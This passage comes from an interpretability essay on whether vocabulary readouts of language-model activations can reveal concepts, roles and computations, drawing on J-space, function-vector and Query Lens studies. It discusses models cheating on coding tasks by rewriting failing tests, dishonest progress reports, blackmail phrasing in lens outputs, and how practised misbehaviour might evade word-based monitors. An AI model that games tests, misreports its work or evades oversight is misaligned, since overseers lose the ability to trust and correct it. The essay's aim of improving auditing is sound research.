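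They then moved the activation at "Berlin" around the grid and asked the model a question whose answer was Berlin. The score for "Berlin" was highest in the word's own cell and fell as the activation moved away. Disturbing the activations along the grid's dimensions made the model's answers much less accurate, while disturbing them in random directions had little or no effect.

A position in this grid has no word of its own. Its effect on the output also depends on the text, since the same position leads to "Berlin" in one story and "France" in another. The Jacobian lens averages over many texts, which should remove most of such an effect. This is a prediction from how the lens works, because Dai and colleagues did not test any vocabulary readout.

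The evidence on roles within a sentence is more mixed. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal representations of sentence pairs in four models. The similarity between two representations depended on the sentences' syntax and not on whether the same person was acting in both. The paper found little evidence of roles in the hidden units, although some attention heads captured them reliably. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), however, reports individual neurons that respond to roles such as the agent, the one who acts. If a model represents roles mainly in its attention patterns, a description of a single activation will not contain them, however many words the description can draw on.

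### The same fact in two formats

Even when an activation contains a fact about someone, the model may be unable to use it to answer a direct question. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied this in the open model Qwen3-32B. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters with traits such as bravery or patience. They then trained probes to recover every character's trait from the activations at later full stops.

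A probe with a single set of directions per trait was right 30 per cent of the time, and one with two sets to choose from was right 47 per cent of the time. One set mainly detected the traits of the character under discussion, and the other those of the character before. The two sets' weights were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so the model stores "this character is tall" and "the previous character was tall" along different directions. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot.

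To find out what the model uses each slot for, they replaced activations in short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." When the question was whether anyone in the list was tall, changing the activations at Alice's words changed the answer, but changing those at Bob's words had virtually no effect, even though a probe can read Alice's trait from them. The results were the same for the question "What is the tall character's name?"

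The model does use the prior-entity slot for other purposes. Altering the information about Alice at the words about Bob shifted the model's answer when the question was who came after Alice. Adding the direction for "the previous character is uncool" at the word "cool" made the model more likely to answer that two neighbouring characters had opposite traits. So the information in the slot can affect a comparison between two people, even though the model cannot retrieve that information on its own.

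The list could mislead an auditor in two ways. Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel between the current-entity slot and the J-space, since the model can report the contents of both. If the parallel holds, facts in the prior-entity slot may be missing from the list. If they do appear, the list at Bob's words would contain both "tall" and "cool" without showing that only one describes Bob. Bogdan and Lindsey used probes rather than lenses, so their experiments do not show which happens.

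Neither slot belongs to a particular speaker. When the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, the same two slots appeared, and their meaning depended on whose turn it was. The models handled descriptions that the user or the assistant gave of themselves no differently. An auditor therefore cannot look up a fixed direction for "what the user wants" and another for "what the model wants", at least in the models Bogdan and Lindsey tested.

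Newer models may handle binding differently. Given "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at saying who does what with which item. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the most consistently correct answers, but Bogdan and Lindsey don't know how these two models do it.

### Whose emotion, and whose belief?

Emotions are a good test of whether a list of words can show who a concept applies to, because a conversation can contain a frightened user and a calm assistant. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) derived directions for 171 emotions from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. The logit lens maps the direction for "afraid" to words such as "panic" and "terror", none of which identifies the frightened person.

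In dialogues, the direction for the user's emotion during the user's turn was very similar to the one for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn. Relabeling the two speakers as Person 1 and Person 2 made little difference. The model uses nearly perpendicular directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's emotion, and the person each direction applies to switches with each turn.

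The researchers also looked for a direction that tracks one character's emotion throughout a text. A probe did well on held-out dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. The model seems to retrieve a person's emotion when it is needed. In sentences about two people with different feelings, the representation of one person's emotion became active again when a word such as "her" referred back to that person. At other positions, an activation may contain no lasting record of who feels what.

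A similar problem arises with statements that someone believes, remembers or imagines. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave small open models short texts in which, for example, a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting. Each text ended by mentioning the object again. At that last mention, probes could recover both colours from Qwen2.5-3B more than 90 per cent of the time, where guessing would achieve 25 per cent. The logit lens also gave both colours higher scores than colours the text had not mentioned. The attention heads that write colours to the output favoured the colour in the painting, so the higher-ranked word may not be the true one.

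A separate part of the activation determines which colour the model gives as its answer. Steele and colleagues controlled this choice by replacing the activation's content along at most four learned directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, this changed the answer to the other colour in every test case, although replacing a random direction also did so 58 per cent of the time.

Directions learned from hypothetical statements also worked for beliefs, past events and other contexts. They scored 0.71 to 0.89 across three model families, where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect on hypothetical statements. A companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), found that the directions that hold a value are largely the same for a character's belief and for reality. If models treat intentions as they treat colours, which these studies did not test,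 "deceive" could look the same whether it is a fact, an accusation or a possibility.

### What context and interventions can settle

An auditor has more than one list, and the first thing to check is the position in the text each came from. Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion directions at the end of the user's message and just before the assistant's reply. The values just before the reply correlated more strongly with the emotion in the reply (0.87) than those at the end of the user's message (0.59). A word that appears in the list from just before the reply is more likely to concern what the model is about to write.

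A word's position alone cannot establish whose thought it reflects. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a cheerful message from a user whose pain was gone after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. At the word "is" in the user's sentence, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". These words describe the assistant's assessment, since the user saw no danger. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the lens showed only words like "pain" and "feels" at the same place.

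Comparing layers can help detect negation. Sofroniew and colleagues measured activity at the emotion word and found that it was about the same in early layers for "feeling" an emotion and "not feeling" it. By the late layers, the activity had fallen almost to zero in the negated version. So an emotion word that persists into late layers is less likely to be one the text has just negated.

Instructions not to think of something are harder to recognise from a word list. Gurnee and colleagues told the model either to think or not to think about each of 40 concepts while it copied a sentence. With either instruction, the concept reached the top five of the word list at some point in nearly every trial. By analogy, a model trying not to deceive anyone might well have "deceive" in its list.

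In that experiment, the other words in the list did separate the two cases. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 per cent of the trials where the model was told not to think of the concept, and "damn" in 82 per cent. Neither appeared when the model was told to think of it. Nearby words can also indicate which option the model has committed to. In the experiment with choices between A and B, the prompt mentioned both repeating and switching, but only the strategy that suited the latest outcome ranked highly.

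A word list does not always contain clues to how its concepts are related. In audits, "fake" has appeared when the model identified a test as staged, when it treated search results as unreliable and when it made up a software bug. Phrases from the oracle lens, such as "blackmail him by revealing", state part of a relation, but the oracle may have added that part itself.

Interventions provide stronger evidence than the list alone because their effects should depend on a word's role. Ablating "deceive" should make the model's reply more honest if the word belongs to a plan to deceive, but less careful if it belongs to a check against deception. Gurnee and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained to reflect on ethical principles. The training had added words such as "honestly" and "truth" to the model's lists and lowered its score for dishonest progress reports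 from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 such words raised the score to 0.22, so in this case the words had been supporting honest behaviour.

Swaps are less useful for studying roles, because they exchange the amounts of two words and leave everything else unchanged. Swapping "user" and "model" in the toy activation (3, 2, 1, 1) gives (3, 1, 2, 1). The list changes to "deceive, model, user", but the fourth number is still 1, so the model is still the deceiver. If both words had equal amounts, the swap would change nothing. To reverse the roles, an experimenter has to find and alter the directions that encode them, as Dai and colleagues did with their grid.

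A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a coloured object and a rule assigning blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Altering one set of directions changed the colour the model reported in every case but never changed the person it chose. Altering a second set changed the person in every case and the reported colour in 32 per cent of cases. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where altering the first set also changed the person in 49 per cent of cases. Ablating "deceive" might likewise change what a model says about its plan without changing the plan.

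## Do models use directions that no word describes?

"Photosynthesis" is too long for a single-token readout, but a lens with a larger vocabulary can list it. Models may also work with things that have no name in any vocabulary, such as the procedure "answer with the opposite of the word you are given" or the operation "add 7". If a model represents these as directions in its activations, it could act on them while a list of words showed only their results, or nothing.

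### Directions that make a model perform a task

Given the text "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a language model will probably continue with "late". The text never states the rule, so the model must infer it from the examples. A function vector is a direction extracted from such examples that makes the model follow the rule without the examples. According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Todd et al. and Hendel et al. discovered these vectors at about the same time.

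In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors from attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block that move information between positions. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples ("hot: short, tall: cold"), which hides the rule and makes the correct answer less likely. They inserted one head's average output into a run on a shuffled prompt and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. The heads with the largest effect mostly attend to the answers in the examples, and the function vector is the sum of their average outputs.

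A simpler recipe compares whole activations at the last token of the prompt:

function vector = average activation with examples − average activation without them

Researchers add a multiple of this vector to an activation, just as they do when they steer with a lens vector.

### Steering without a readable answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) uses the simpler recipe to compare what function vectors can make a model do with what the logit lens can read. The 12 tasks, each worded eight ways, include giving a word's opposite, a country's capital, a Spanish translation, a past tense and a first letter. The six models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

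To score steering, Nadaf added the vector at the last token of a question without examples, tried a range of layers and strengths, and kept the best result. For most tasks, the model's output counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the next three to five tokens. To score reading, Nadaf ran the question without the vector and checked how often the first token of the correct answer was in the logit lens's top ten tokens, again at the best layer. Nadaf counted either method as successful if it scored above 10 per cent. One task, reversing the sentiment of a sentence, needed a different measure.

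Of the 72 combinations of task and model, both methods succeeded in 58 and both failed in one. In 10, the vector steered the model to the answer although the lens could not read it. Nadaf had expected the opposite pattern, a readable answer without successful steering, but this occurred in only three cases, all in Mistral. One involved spelling words backwards and two involved reversing sentiment. (The paper also states that steering did at least as well as the lens on every task in every model, which these three cases contradict.)

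The gap between steering and the lens was largest when the instruction-tuned Llama had to name a word's first letter, where steering succeeded 96 per cent of the time and the lens 5 per cent. In the base Llama, adding a vector at layer 4 of 32 produced the right capital for 88 per cent of countries, while the lens found the right capital for at most 6 per cent.

The result for capitals is less striking than it looks. The logit lens did best at layer 32, the last layer, where it gives the model's own next-token prediction and so cannot miss a token the model is about to produce. This means that without the vector, the expected token was among the model's ten most likely next tokens for only 6 per cent of countries. The model might have been about to produce something else first, or to produce the capital with a different token, such as one that includes the preceding space.

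The scoring also favours steering, because a steered answer counts even if it comes a few tokens later, while the lens must show the answer's first token immediately. In one of the ten cases, the base Llama has to name the category a thing belongs to. Elsewhere, the paper gives the average steering accuracy for this case as 8.5 per cent, which is below the threshold.

Nadaf also applied the lens to runs with the vector added. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, this raised the lens's success on the colours of objects from 1 to 92 per cent, so later layers had turned the vector into an answer the lens could detect. In the base Llama, the lens still found at most 8 per cent of capitals and 4 per cent of first letters. Nadaf suggests that in Llama and Gemma the vectors change which positions the model attends to, or how its MLP blocks respond, without producing an answer where the lens can detect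 it. The scoring problem could also have lowered these figures.

The paper also replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens, in case the unembedding matrix was misreading coordinates that contained the answer. It counts 14 cases of steering without reading for this check, rather than 10, and 13 of them remained. But this tuned lens could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so it could not undo the swapped coordinates in the toy model from the first section. A full tuned lens or a Jacobian lens could undo the swap, but the study used neither.

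Finally, Nadaf trained a small neural network to recover the answer from the activations, and a control network on randomly shuffled answers. The first network beat the control in five of the ten cases, so in those cases the activations held information about the answer that the lens could not read. Three of the other five cases concern the colours of objects. There are so few colours that the control had the right one in its top ten 88 to 99 per cent of the time, which left the test little chance of detecting a real signal.

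### The words a function vector points to

When Nadaf put the function vectors directly through the logit lens, even those for plurals, past tenses and Spanish translation gave fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman", although they could steer a model with over 90 per cent accuracy. Depending on the model, only 0.3 to 3.5 per cent of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to the task. The vector for first letters was a partial exception because about 82 per cent of its tokens in the base Llama were single characters, though not the correct ones. This measure counts only correct answers, so a vector for opposites that pointed to the word "opposite" would score zero even though it named its task.

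*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, however, cites earlier work in which function vectors did correspond to interpretable words. Nadaf reports that Todd and colleagues found that the words a vector points to are not enough to construct a working one. Both findings could hold if one part of a vector points to relevant words and another part produces much of its effect. Researchers could test this by splitting function vectors into a J-space component and a remainder, as Gurnee and colleagues did with concept vectors.

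Depth may also matter. Many of the vectors worked best at early layers, and layer 4 of 32 is in the first third of the network. In that part of Claude Sonnet 4.5, even the Jacobian lens gave unreadable lists. A vector at that depth could therefore look like noise even if a word describes it.

### One operation with a name and one without

The sum (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 illustrates how much it can matter whether an operation has a name. In Claude Opus 4.5, the Jacobian lens shows the values 21, 42 and 49 one after another. Gurnee and colleagues studied how a model gets from one value to the next by building an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal components contribute to which, for the same sum in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method splits each activation into a few lens vectors, which become nodes labelled with their words, and a remainder, which becomes an unlabelled node. The arrows between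 nodes are calculated from derivatives, which measure how much a node in one layer contributes to the amount of a lens vector in the next.

The graph has nodes for 21, 42 and 49. The 42 node gets input from the 21 node and from one labelled "doubled". A "mult" node traces back to the multiplication sign, but the number 2 has no node. The model seems to have merged "multiply" and "2" into a single operation, doubling, which has a single-token name in English. The arrow from "doubled" to 42 is weak, so the researchers tested the graph with swaps at every position in the upper half of the layers.

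| Original | Replacement | Answer this implies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| doubled | tripled | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top prediction |
| 42 | 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top prediction |
| 21 | 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 becomes the top prediction |
| 7 | another number | depends on the number | Implied answer much more likely, but 49 stays first |
| 17 or 4 | another number | depends on the number | Almost no effect |

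Putting 63 in place of two different values leads to two different answers, so the model goes on calculating with the new value.

The additions are less visible. The 21 node appears with its value already worked out. It gets some input from a "seventeen" node and from the remainder at the token "17", but nothing from the 4. Swapping either number has almost no effect, so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this addition takes place outside the J-space. But the swaps covered only the upper half of the layers, and they may have had little effect because the model had already read the two numbers by then.

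In the last step, the 49 node gets input from the 42 node and from the remainder at the token "7", but no node is labelled 7. The researchers suggest that the model may have partly merged "plus" and "7" into one operation, as it did with doubling. No token means "adding 7", so the lens could not label this operation even if the model represented it as a single direction.

The swaps are better evidence than the arrows in the graph, which is only a partial account. Most of the influence on the answer passes through unlabelled remainders, and the researchers selected the part of the graph they show. The method that picks the lens vectors can also choose a close but wrong one, such as 26 or 29 while the model is still forming 21.

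### Why swapping number words fails

The clearest failure of swaps also involves numbers. Gurnee and colleagues made 48 swaps each for countries, months, animals and numbers. At normal strength, 42 of the country swaps gave the expected answer, but none of the number swaps did. Doubling the strength raised the total number of successful swaps across all four categories from 76 to 101.

They offer two explanations. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, so that the lens vectors for numbers play no part. Or it may represent each number along a direction that differs from the lens vector for the number's token, in which case the swap exchanges the wrong directions. Before the swaps, the lens vectors for number words were less active than those in any other category, but both explanations predict this, so it doesn't favor either one.

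The sum makes it harder to choose between them, because swapping 21 or 42 did change the answer, so lens vectors for some numbers evidently take part in calculation. The model computed 21 and 42 itself, whereas 4, 17 and the number words were all in the prompt. It may handle a number from the prompt differently from a result that a later step uses. This can't be a general rule about words in the prompt, since the countries were in the prompt too.

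Under both explanations, the model can calculate with a number that the list does not show. A better estimate of the number directions would fix a mismatch, but it would not reveal a calculation that never uses the J-space.

### What later layers read from a direction

A direction that points to no sensible word can still affect the output by changing what later layers do. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang et al., 2026) studies this for the features of sparse autoencoders, many of which have top tokens unrelated to what activates them. An active feature adds its direction v to the residual stream. Applying the logit lens to v gives the feature's direct effect, which is the change in token scores if no later block responded to v. But later blocks read the residual stream, and v may change what they write to it. This change is the feature's indirect effect.

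For small changes, each later block multiplies the change by I + J. The identity matrix I passes the change along, and the block's Jacobian J describes the block's response. With two later blocks, the change at the end is:

(I + J_2)(I + J_1) v = v + J_1 v + J_2 v + J_2 J_1 v

The last term is the second block's response to the first block's output. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to v alone, while Query Lens applies it to all the terms.

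Suppose the activations in the toy model have a fourth number that none of the three tokens' rows uses, and a feature's direction is (0, 0, 0, 1). The logit lens then scores "spider", "eight" and "the" at 0. If a later block adds twice the fourth number to the first, the final change is (2, 0, 0, 1), and "spider" scores 2. A real feature in GPT-2 small behaves similarly. The logit lens lists tokens such as "soDeliveryDate" and a row of angle brackets, while Query Lens lists "forestry", "deforestation" and "WWF".

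Lee and colleagues tested the lists on four small models. They steered with each feature on 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and noted the 25 tokens whose rank rose most. The table gives the percentage of those tokens that were also in each lens's top 25.

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1 | 5.4 | 10.6 |
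| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3 | 8.1 | 9.4 |

Including indirect effects helps in every model, but even the best list misses at least about 85 per cent of the tokens that a feature promotes. The relative gain is larger for features in earlier layers, which have more blocks after them, but the scores there are lower.

A second version of Query Lens predicts which input tokens would activate a feature most. Depending on the model, its predictions included 14 to 39 per cent of the tokens that most strongly activated a feature, compared with at most 12 per cent for the logit lens. When a feature promotes no recognisable words, the tokens that activate it may be a better clue to what it does.

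Like Query Lens, the Jacobian lens includes indirect effects. Query Lens computes them on a reference input, while the Jacobian lens averages them over many texts and can lose those that depend heavily on context.

Directions that affect attention are a likely example. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) traces how a feature changes the queries and keys of the next layer's attention heads. A head compares the query at one position with the keys at others and takes information from the positions that match best. A feature that alters a query changes which positions those are, so the resulting word depends on the text there. When Gurnee and colleagues left out derivatives through queries and keys, the Jacobian lens found known intermediates about equally well, so it seems to gain little from such effects.

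Lee and colleagues also propose that each layer reads features through its own small subspace, which they call a channel. In GPT-2 small, they approximated each layer's responses to 1,000 features with a linear map restricted to 64 of the 768 dimensions. Maps for the same receiving layer overlapped much more than maps for different receiving layers. But they calculated the overlap between the directions in which the responses lie, so it is evidence more about what each layer writes than about what it reads. If the hypothesis is right, some layers could exchange information along directions that match no token, much like the private directions that Neel Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to miss.

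### A tendency stored as a procedure

None of these experiments involves misbehaviour, so any conclusion about it is an inference. A model might learn "when a test fails, change the test" and store it the same way as "give the opposite". An auditor who read the list before the model acted might then find no word for the tendency. Nadaf also warns that safety monitoring based on vocabulary readouts may miss a function vector that someone adds to a model.

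The results of a procedure may be easier to see than the procedure. In the sum, the lens showed 21 but not most of the addition that produced it, and in Mistral readable answers appeared in the layers after the function vector. A model that rewrites a failing test has to identify the test and choose new text, and those steps may put a word such as "fake" in the list. An auditor could then catch the model while it rewrites the test, but could not tell beforehand that it was disposed to do so.

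Researchers could test this by taking the average activation over examples in which a model hides a failed test and subtracting the average over examples in which it reports the failure. They could then add the difference to the model's activations just before it writes a progress report. If the model began to hide failures while its Jacobian lens lists stayed the same, the lists would have failed to show the tendency.

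## Which computations do not depend on the readable words?

A list of single tokens cannot show the operation "adding 7", because no single token means that. Even when a concept has its own token, the model may not use the direction for that token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes writes Spanish, breaks lines at the right width or keeps to the past tense without using the directions for "Spanish", "forty" or "past". Those words may not appear in its lists, although a list can show them. The paper also proposes a rule for which tasks need the readable words.

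### A word that is present but unused

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight short prose passages that never name the language they are in. Each passage came with one of four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depends on it, continuing the passage, or saying whether the passage switches languages partway through. They then repeated the tasks while swapping the passage's language for another at the tokens of the question. The table shows the results for a Spanish passage when they swapped "Spanish" for "French".

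| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language switches (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

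Across the eight passages, the named language and the answers that depend on it followed the swap on essentially every trial, while the continuations and the answers about a switch hardly changed. But the language's name appeared in the lists about equally often for all four kinds of task, so you couldn't tell from the lists whether the model was using it. *J-Space* interprets these results as two routes to the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for report and flexible reasoning, with the swap disrupting only the second.

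The swap covered only the tokens of the question. The words of the passage kept their original activations, and the model could attend to them while continuing the text. It could also have encoded the French sentence while reading it. So the experiment does not rule out that continuing a passage depends on the J-space elsewhere in the prompt. The contrast between the tasks is still informative, because the unaltered passage was equally available when the model named an author, yet the swap changed its answer in that task.

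### Information that works without its word

Text in narrow columns breaks after a roughly fixed number of characters, so a model that continues it has to keep track of line length. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages and asked it either to continue the passage with the same line width, to say how many characters a line contained, or to give the first letter of that number. It succeeded on nearly every trial of each task.

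When the model continued one passage, it broke lines at about the right column, and no number was among the readout's top three words at any position in the prompt. When asked how long the line was, it answered 46, and numbers were in the top three at twenty positions. When asked for the first letter of the length, spelled out, it answered "F", for "forty", and numbers were in the top three at even more positions, although the model never wrote one.

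The researchers also replaced every number in the forties with its counterpart in the sixties, this time at every token position. The reported width changed from 46 to 65 (an exact exchange would give 66) and the letter changed from "F" to "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were.

The unchanged line breaks are only weak evidence that the model does not use the "46" and "66" directions to break lines. A swap exchanges the amounts of two lens vectors, so if an activation contains little of either, the swap changes almost nothing, and the line would break in the same place even if the model relied on those directions. A better test would be to add "66" at the strength it has when the model reports a width, and see whether the lines get longer. The stronger evidence is that the lists contained no numbers while the model broke its lines correctly, since doing so requires some record of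 line length.

Grammar and style give similar results. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues put one of two questions before the same passage. The model had to either give the next word, which it can choose well only if it has registered some property of the text, or name that property. They tested verb tense, part of speech, British or American spelling, register, grammatical number and tone.

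When the model had to name the property, the property's name appeared in the readout at several positions in the passage. When it had to predict the next word, the name appeared at few or no positions, but its predictions still fitted the property in every case, such as continuing a passage in British spelling with "colour". The passage was identical both times, so only the task can explain the difference.

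The verb tense probe mentioned earlier shows that activations contain information about tense outside the J-space. Even without its J-space component, the probe still responded strongly to real past-tense sentences, while "past" ranked far down the lists.

The word predictions don't show where in the activation the model keeps the information it uses, so that information may not be the record the probe found. To connect the two findings, an experimenter would have to alter the activation along the probe's direction and check whether the next word changes tense. The paper does not report such a test.

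### Opposite mistakes

An auditor can therefore overlook a computation that the lists don't show, or misjudge what a listed word does. Someone who searched the lists for numbers to find out whether the model was tracking line length would wrongly conclude that it was not. Someone who saw "Spanish" at the question might wrongly assume that it kept the model writing in Spanish. Swapping that word for another can correct the mistake about Spanish, but the mistake about line length is harder to discover because nothing in the lists suggests what to test.

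Questioning a model also changes what the lists contain. If an auditor asks a model whether it is being tested, words about testing may appear because of the question. They would show that the model can work out the answer, but not that the answer influenced anything it did before the auditor asked.

### Removing the ten strongest words

Each swap changed one chosen concept. To find out more broadly which tasks need the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten most active lens vectors at each token position. They used light, medium and heavy ablations, which differed in how many layers they covered. They left out the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, because removing a word the model was about to write would spoil its answer without affecting its reasoning.

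Heavy ablation of the lens vectors reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to almost zero. On ordinary text, the model's top prediction changed much less often. The changed predictions tended to depend on something the model had to infer from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. After ablation, the model still continued the text fluently but made a more generic guess.

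The researchers then ran fourteen tasks and compared the scores with those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which they left intact.

| Effect of ablation on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even when heavy | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
| Score falls well below that of Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, trivia questions, analogies, decoding a cipher that shifts each letter, summaries, translation, writing sonnets |
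| Much smaller when the model writes out its steps | School mathematics problems, answered directly or with written reasoning |

Gurnee and colleagues explain the mathematics result by noting that the model can reread its written steps. Once it has written "42", for example, it no longer has to hold the number in the J-space. Written reasoning may therefore reduce what a vocabulary readout can show, but an auditor can examine the written steps too.

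The groups in the table also differ in what the model has to write. The answer is a label, a letter or something already in the prompt in all five tasks that survive, while the seven that fail require the model to produce words of its own. This difference may also explain the results. The Jacobian lens detects words that the model may write several tokens later, but the ablation spared only likely next tokens. In a translation or a sonnet, the ablation may therefore have removed words the model was preparing to write, which would damage the text even if the model's reasoning were intact.

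The results for factual knowledge fit this explanation. The paper lists recalling a single fact among the tasks that do not need the J-space, and performance on multiple-choice exam questions holds up after ablation. Performance collapses on trivia questions, which also ask for facts but require the model to supply the answer itself.

A task that survives the ablation may still use the J-space. The ablation removed ten vectors per position, but a typical position in the readable layers has about 25 active ones. It also skipped some layers. A simple classification might need only the vectors that remained.

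Another experiment avoids some of these problems because it removes no words directly. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads that were best at copying J-space content from one token position to others. In the layers where the effect was largest, 67 per cent of the top 25 words stayed in the lists, compared with 86 per cent when they switched off random heads in the same layers. The model's top prediction for the next token changed at 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

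Removing the copying heads impaired the model's reports about its own activations far more. When the experimenters implanted a concept and asked the model what it noticed, it named the concept 54 per cent of the time with all heads working and 9 per cent without the copying heads. This supports the idea that reports depend on the J-space much more than ordinary text prediction does.

### The proposed rule, and how it could become circular

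Gurnee and colleagues propose that a model needs the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context calls for, but can do without it for routine processing. In the line-width tasks, for example, a model always uses the character count in the same way to break a line, but to find the count's first letter it has to combine the count with an operation specified only in the question. Anthropic's summary of the research describes a workspace for deliberate reasoning "amidst a sea of more automatic, inflexible processing".

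The rule comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain runs many specialised processes at once and that people become aware of information when it enters a workspace all these processes can access. Information can also affect behaviour without awareness. In blindsight, for example, people report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but guess the location of objects there better than chance. Gurnee and colleagues compare blindsight to a model that breaks lines correctly while its lists contain no numbers.

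The rule risks becoming true by definition. The paper calls a task automatic after finding that it does not need the J-space, and suggests that this independence could serve as the definition of "automatic" in a language model. Under that definition, no result could contradict the claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space, and an auditor could not use it to predict which tasks will leave words in the lists.

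A testable prediction requires classifying the tasks before running the experiment. Some tasks are easy to classify, and Gurnee and colleagues say they chose their examples for that reason. Others could be classified either way. Asking whether a passage switches languages requires the model to report something about the text, so the task might have counted as flexible, but the swap did not affect it. Finding the odd one out requires comparing several items in a way that depends on the list, but the model could still do it after the ablation. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space.

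Tests from research on people offer a way to sort tasks in advance. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, recommend several tests for which human experiments already indicate whether awareness is necessary. Their suggestions led to new experiments on Claude.

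One of these experiments compares naming a concept with avoiding it. The model read a sentence that implied a concept, such as France, by describing a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either that country or a different one. People can say the first thing that comes to mind without awareness, but deliberately avoiding it requires awareness. The theory therefore predicts that ablating "France" will harm avoidance more than naming.

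Gurnee and colleagues ran the test on 63 items. Ablating the implied concept in the earlier readable layers barely affected naming but made the model fail to avoid the concept about five times as often. Suppressing another concept from the same category by the same amount had a much smaller effect. In the later readable layers, ablation made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction, presumably because those layers prepare the output.

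Another test is based on conditioning. People can learn, without awareness, that one signal predicts another if the two overlap in time, but they need awareness if a second or two separates them. In the language model version, the first word of a sequence determines the last ("violin" at the start means "river" at the end), and a varying number of distracting words separates them. In preliminary results that Dehaene and Naccache describe, ablating the J-space impaired the model's prediction across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

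Both results match predictions from outside the J-space research, so they are better evidence for the rule than the fourteen tasks. But the predictions depend on the assumption that what is automatic for a person is also automatic for a language model. A model trained on huge amounts of text may have practised very different things than people have.

The lens may also miss part of the model's workspace. In another contribution to the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical set of representations that the model actually uses as a workspace. That set might include a concept with no token of its own, such as "sheepdog", or separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that something happens to. If a task relies on representations that the lens misses, the model could still perform the task after the lens vectors are removed. The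 processing would then look automatic even though the model was reasoning flexibly.

### Could practised misbehaviour leave no words?

If some processing bypasses the readable words, some misbehaviour might as well. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They write that a misaligned behaviour "reinforced enough to become a fixed circuit might do likewise", and they do not claim that all strategic or misaligned thinking passes through the J-space. Their argument needs three premises:

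1. A model can carry out some computations that affect its output without the readable words.
2. Enough practice can turn a computation that needs those words into one that does not.
3. Training can give a model that much practice at misbehaving.

The line-width experiment is good evidence for the first premise, since the model used a quantity that never appeared in its lists. The third premise is plausible because reinforcement learning can reward the model many times for a trick that the grader accepts, such as changing a failing test.

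The second premise has the least support. Practice makes skills automatic in people, but the paper does not follow any task in a model from unfamiliar to practised. It compares different tasks in a finished model, and those tasks may differ for reasons other than practice. Translation even seems to count against the premise, because a large language model has presumably practised it a great deal, yet performance collapsed under ablation. That collapse is weak evidence, however, if the ablation removed words that the model was about to write.

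To test this directly, researchers could train a model to misbehave in one specific way and save copies of it during training. For each copy, they would record how often related words appear and whether ablating them stops the misbehaviour. If practice makes misbehaviour automatic, later copies should still misbehave, but the words should appear less often or ablating them should have less effect. The paper reports no test of this kind.

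The closest evidence comes from two trained models. In a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks through reinforcement learning, words such as "fake" and "trick" became more common in the readout lists after that training, so more practice did not remove them. But many of these words had already appeared when the model had been trained only on documents describing the cheats. The researchers also counted the words without ablating them, so the cheating may not have depended on them.

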